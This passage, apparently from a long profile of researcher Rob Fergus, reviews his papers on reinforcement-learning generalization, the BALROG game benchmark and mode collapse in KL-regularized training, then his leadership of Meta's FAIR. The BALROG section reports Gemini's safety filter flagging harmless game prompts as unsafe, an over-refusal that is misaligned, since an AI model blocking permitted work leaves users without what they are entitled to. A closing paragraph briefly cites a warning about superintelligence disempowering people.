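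Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found another cause of memorization. Agents that learn from images normally use one network for both the policy and the value function. In the game Ninja, two levels can start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but different backgrounds. The best move in both is to go right. But a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, and later rewards count for less. If each step of delay cut the reward of 10 by 1%, the two starting positions would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

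To predict those values, the network has to identify which level it is in, and the background is an easy way to do so. For example, it learns to treat a black background as a sign that the level is nearly finished. Because the policy uses the same internal features, its choices can also come to depend on the background, and it may choose badly in a new level with a different one. As with adversarial examples, the network relies on a pattern that happened to help in training but that a person would ignore.

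Karl Cobbe and colleagues had found that simply splitting the network in two made training drastically worse, because the policy learns useful features largely from the value signal. Raileanu and Fergus therefore kept a separate value network and trained the policy network to predict the advantage as well, which is how much better an action is than following the current policy. The advantage depends much less on the length of the level than the value does.

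They also trained a second program, a discriminator, to predict which of two moments in a game came first from the policy network's features. They trained the policy network to push that prediction toward 50–50, which removes information from the features about how much of the level remains. Removing this information suits games like Ninja, but would probably hurt in a game where the right move depends on the time left. Their full method, IDAAC, set a new record on Procgen.

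### BALROG and language models as players

Language models learn about games from the text they are trained on. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests whether that knowledge helps them play. Fergus was the tenth of thirteen authors, who presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The test has six games, ranging from BabyAI, where a person can finish a task in seconds, to NetHack, a dungeon game that can take years to master. The model receives a description of its situation and responds with its next action. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress through the game.

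The original scores, from 2024, are now out of date. The best model on text alone was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 32.64%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o with 32.34%. Adding pictures cut GPT-4o's score to 22.56%. Performance was near zero on MiniHack, a set of smaller tasks built on NetHack, and the best score on NetHack itself was 1.57%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. Google's Gemini models scored zero in one text game because Google's safety filter flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe.

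*GlyphBench* (2026) reports that by September 2026 a newer model, Astra, scored 65% on MiniHack with BALROG's original descriptions and 85% when a grid of symbols replaced them. Paglieri's group listed five MiniHack tasks, Epoch AI's *BALROG* page lists four, and *AutoMem* (2026) used eight, so the rise in scores since 2024 can't be measured exactly, though the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain most of it. The 20-point difference between the two formats also means that some of what looked like poor planning was trouble reading the descriptions.

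Paglieri and colleagues found a "knowing-doing" gap. In NetHack, models often died from eating rotten food or ended the game by walking out of the dungeon, although they correctly identified both as dangerous when asked separately. This matters for safety testing because a model that can state a rule when questioned may still break it during a task.

BALROG is the only paper in this group that gives safety as part of its purpose. It describes rigorous, safe evaluation as key to assessing the risks of using such agents in the real world. Its ethics statement adds that simulated worlds, where people can easily interpret an agent's behavior, are crucial for building safe agents. The statement also calls making agents follow human intentions an important question, though the paper doesn't test any way of doing so. The papers on memory, communication, self-play and Procgen present their work as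 making agents more capable, not as safety research.

### Why training narrows a model's answers

Companies also use reinforcement learning to finish training language models, and a model often gives less varied answers afterward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that giving less varied answers is usually the best way to meet the training objective. They want variety because it helps with creative writing, scientific discovery and exploration during training. Fergus is the fourth of five authors, and ICLR accepted the paper for 2026.

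The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the original one. The penalty keeps the new model from drifting too far, and β sets its strength. If training succeeds perfectly, the odds between two answers A and B come out as:

P(B) / P(A) = [P₀(B) / P₀(A)] × exp((R(B) − R(A)) / β)

P₀ is the original model's probability and R is the reward. Suppose the original model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and both are good answers. This is how often the perfectly trained model would give B:

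| Penalty strength β | A and B earn the same reward | B earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.0455 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% |

When two answers earn equal rewards, the rarer one stays rarer at any value of β. Equal rewards are normal in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1. When rewards differ, only one value of β gives an even split, and a weak penalty makes the model almost always give the higher-reward answer, even if the difference is tiny. GX-Chen and colleagues say that values of β as low as 0.001 are common. At that setting, if two answers were equally likely under the original model, a reward advantage of 0.1 would make one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

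Their fix, MARA, changes the rewards. Among the answers above a quality threshold, it finds the one the original model was most likely to give, then adds a bonus to the others just large enough to make them all equally likely. In the equal-reward example, B's bonus would be β × ln 9, or about 0.02 when β is 0.01.

To test this, they trained a small language model to answer "1" or "2" and gave full reward for either. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split. The formula doesn't fully explain the collapse, because it predicts that the original odds survive and so can't account for the runs that settled on "2". Chance during training probably contributed.

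In a chat test, the better version of MARA produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.88 for a standard method, and scored higher with a reward model it had not trained on. One measure of variety in meaning barely changed and stayed below the original model's. In a drug-design test, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules, 6,834 instead of 6,569 in one setting.

The paper's title is misleading because it implies that the KL penalty causes the loss of variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety keeps falling without the penalty and that the penalty preserves some of it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula fits both accounts, since a larger β keeps the model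 closer to its original odds.

Researchers disagree more about which form of the penalty to use. The KL divergence gives different results depending on which model comes first. A common view, found in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that the "reverse" order used in most training tends to make a model settle on one kind of answer, while the "forward" order tends to make it cover them all. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) supports this view with experiments in which the forward version produced several styles of solution and the reverse version produced one. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the order matters less than β, the rewards and the original probabilities, and in their "1 or 2" test neither order kept the answers varied without MARA. Both findings could hold, because a forward penalty may preserve styles that the original model already used often,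 but when rewards are equal it still does not raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

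## Head of FAIR since 2025, and what he has said about openness, safety and human-level AI

When Fergus returned to Meta in May 2025, FAIR had about 1,000 employees, up from roughly 45 in 2015. But it no longer built the company's best-known AI models, and former employees disagreed with its managers about whether it had much of a future.

### "Dying a slow death" or "a new beginning"

A month before the appointment, Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* that many of the seven former Meta employees interviewed described several years of decline. In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, and many researchers left. The lab regained its standing in early 2023 by building Llama, the first freely available language model that could rival those of OpenAI and Google. Within six months, more than half of the 14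 researchers who wrote the Llama paper had left, many of them after a fight with another Meta research team over computing power.

In January 2024 Meta put FAIR into a single group with GenAI, its product team for generative AI, and GenAI took over Llama. FAIR had little to do with Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Critics said Meta had rushed the release and might have inflated the model's test scores.

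Former staff also said FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams, while Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion in a year on AI infrastructure. Meta declined to comment on how it divided its computing power. One researcher, who left in 2021, remembered that he could pitch a project in robotics, vision or speech to his manager and simply start work on it. He thought companies across the industry were now pushing people into generative AI.

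Some former employees did not mind the change. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR, called the early years a "honeymoon period" and thought a return to building products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, because companies that want fundamental research should give the money to universities without conditions. Another former researcher expected exploratory work to come back once companies had exploited the current methods.

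LeCun, who was running FAIR temporarily, told Goldman that it was "more like a new beginning". He said that with GenAI handling products, FAIR could return to long-term research on what he calls advanced machine intelligence, or AMI. He uses AMI to mean machines that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as animals and people do. He prefers the term to AGI, which he considers misleading. Meta said its commitment to FAIR remained strong.

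The critics had all left the company, and some spoke anonymously, while LeCun and Meta had an obvious interest in reassuring staff and recruits. LeCun accepted that GenAI now made the products, but he and the critics disagreed about whether Meta would keep funding research with no foreseeable product.

### The appointment

The position opened when Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR for two years, resigned in April. Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025) noted that she was leaving at a time of intense competition in AI. Pineau, LeCun and Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, looked outside the company for a successor and chose Fergus, one of FAIR's first two professors. He came from DeepMind, which had been through a similar change when Google merged it with its other AI research group and shifted more of the combined lab's effort to its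 Gemini models.

Fergus announced his return on LinkedIn. According to Digital Watch, he thanked Pineau and reaffirmed Meta's long-term commitment to AI. The same report gives his aim as moving FAIR toward "human-level technology experiences", but this is weak evidence of what he believes. In April, before choosing a new head of FAIR, Meta had told Goldman that the lab's long-term research would bring it closer to "delivering human-level experiences", so Fergus may have been repeating the company's wording. The phrase is also much vaguer than "AGI" and could describe a voice assistant that is as easy to talk to as a person.

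GenAI had already taken over Llama when Fergus became head of FAIR, so he was not put in charge of Meta's main language models, the ones most of its AI users would use. Digital Watch's description of FAIR's work as supporting Llama makes his job sound closer to those models than it was.

### FAIR inside Meta Superintelligence Labs

On 27 May, three days before Pineau was due to leave, Cox split Meta's other AI staff into two teams. One handled products such as the Meta AI assistant. The other, called AGI Foundations, took on Llama and work on reasoning, voice and multimedia. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that FAIR, which Fergus ran, remained separate from both.

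FAIR's separate status lasted about a month. On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and put FAIR inside it. He chose Alexandr Wang to lead the division as chief AI officer. Wang had founded Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, and Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in it.

In August Wang divided MSL into four groups, according to the DIGITIMES reporters Chang and Wang:

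| Group | Work | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Large language models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Long-term research | Rob Fergus |
| Products and Applied Research | Consumer products | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | Computing infrastructure | Aparna Ramani |

Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* gives FAIR's goal as "advanced machine intelligence", the same goal LeCun had set out in April. Fergus therefore kept his post and FAIR kept its long-term purpose, but Wang led both the division and the group that built its language models. Capital Brief, citing The Information, reported that this was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months.

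Meta was already considering staff cuts in August, and in October it eliminated about 600 jobs at MSL, a division of roughly 3,000 people. The following week it moved Vishal Shah, who had run its metaverse work for four years, to AI products under Friedman. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) described the move as a sign that the company was still working out how to organize its teams. The figure of 600 covers the whole division, so it doesn't show how much FAIR shrank under Fergus.

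### LeCun's departure and tighter rules on publishing

On 11 November 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Financial Times report that LeCun planned to leave Meta and start a company. He left later that month. According to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he is executive chairman of the company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is named after the research goal he had set for FAIR.

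eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup* described him as having led FAIR since 2013. In fact he gave up the directorship in 2018 and later filled in for a few weeks after Pineau resigned. By the time he left, Fergus had been head of FAIR for about six months, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist.

LeCun objected to Meta's growing focus on large language models and on more closed, product-driven work, which he called a dead end. The Decoder cited Bloomberg reports that he had struggled to get money for fundamental research while Meta spent billions on new projects and recruits. If those reports are right, they support what FAIR's former staff had said in April, because LeCun had promised a new beginning and then had trouble getting it funded. Other reported reasons for his exit were political differences and his reduced influence after Wang's arrival.

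Meta also tightened its control over which research its staff could publish. The Decoder reported that FAIR researchers saw this as a limit on their academic freedom. LeCun had asked for freedom to publish before he agreed to set up the lab in 2013, and it had helped Fergus recruit. A company might review papers more strictly to protect its products or to keep dangerous methods from spreading, and the researchers' complaint alone doesn't show which reason mattered to Meta.

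It also doesn't show what Fergus thought of the new rules. He was responsible for the researchers who disliked them, but he also worked for the company that imposed them. He may have defended them, resisted them or tried to soften them. His decision to stay when LeCun left doesn't show that he agreed with them, since people stay in jobs for many reasons.

### What Meta and Fergus still published

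Fergus continued to publish. *Cambrian-S: Towards Spatial Supersensing in Video* appeared at ICLR in 2026, and ML Anthology lists him among its 14 authors. In 2015 he had told Popular Science that video was the next problem for his team at FAIR. His co-authors on *Cambrian-S* include LeCun and Li Fei-Fei, with whom he had created the Caltech-101 image collection two decades earlier. Half of the 14 authors had also worked on *Cambrian-1*, a 2024 paper with "fully open" in its title. The new title doesn't include those words, but a title is a poor guide to whether a team released its code and data.

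*Cambrian-S* shows that the head of FAIR could still co-author public research. It is less useful for judging the new publication rules, because Fergus and LeCun were both NYU professors as well as Meta employees, and a FAIR researcher without a university post may have found it harder to publish.

Outside researchers also continued to use Meta's image models. In July 2026 *Reimagining Independence*, a post Meta filed under "Open Source", described how the University of Pittsburgh was using them in robots that assist people. One of FAIR's best-known image models is Segment Anything 2, which picks out any chosen object in a picture or video.

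Meta was less open with its language models. MSL's first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and LabIndex's *Meta* lists it as proprietary, unlike the Llama models before it. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under a license that lets anyone use and modify it. By then Meta was deciding what to release model by model. Wang's TBD Lab was responsible for language models, so the decision to keep Muse Spark closed is very weak evidence of Fergus's own views.

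The company has also changed how it describes FAIR. The lab's original mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all", as Goldman quoted it. Meta now says on its website that FAIR pursues advanced machine intelligence "to accelerate the potential of future Meta products for the benefit of people". That sentence leaves out open research. The page features Segment Anything 2, a model from 2024, so Meta may well have written that description before Fergus came back.

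### Whether he still runs FAIR

LabIndex lists Fergus as director of FAIR, in an undated entry whose latest news item is from April 2026. The directory is not always right about titles, and wrongly calls LeCun the chief executive of his new company. Whether Fergus still held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

At the end of June, Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, joined MSL as a vice president of AI research, bringing many of the staff of Virtue AI, the safety company she co-founded. Song said she was joining to help shape Meta's safety and security work. *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026) does not mention Fergus, though its headline could suggest that she had taken his job.

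### Fergus's own statements

Fergus made his clearest remarks on openness to CNBC in September 2018, about releasing code to attract recruits. They don't show whether he would favor releasing the weights of a powerful language model. His LinkedIn post of May 2025, as Digital Watch summarized it, concerned Meta's long-term commitment to AI, which the company could keep while publishing less.

The closest Fergus has come to a statement on safety is in BALROG, a 2024 paper he co-wrote with 12 others while at Google DeepMind, which makes the case for careful evaluation of AI agents. He presumably did not object to the wording, but any of the 13 could have written it, and it doesn't commit any of them to a view on how large the risks are.

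His view of human-level AI is less clear. He took over a lab whose official goal was in LeCun's words, and LeCun doubts that today's language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. Fergus's own research doesn't suggest that he has given up on them. Since 2024 he has co-written papers on training language models to write code, testing them as agents and keeping their answers varied. But a researcher can study language models without expecting them to lead to AGI, so the papers don't show whether he expects that.

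Wang, who leads the division that includes FAIR, has publicly expressed much more worry about AI. In November 2026 he warned that superintelligence could disempower people or drive them extinct, and said that "we should not be okay with a handover of society to AI". His warning doesn't show whether Fergus agrees. The 2018 remarks and the LinkedIn post, as reported, don't cover when Fergus expects AGI or how governments should regulate AI.
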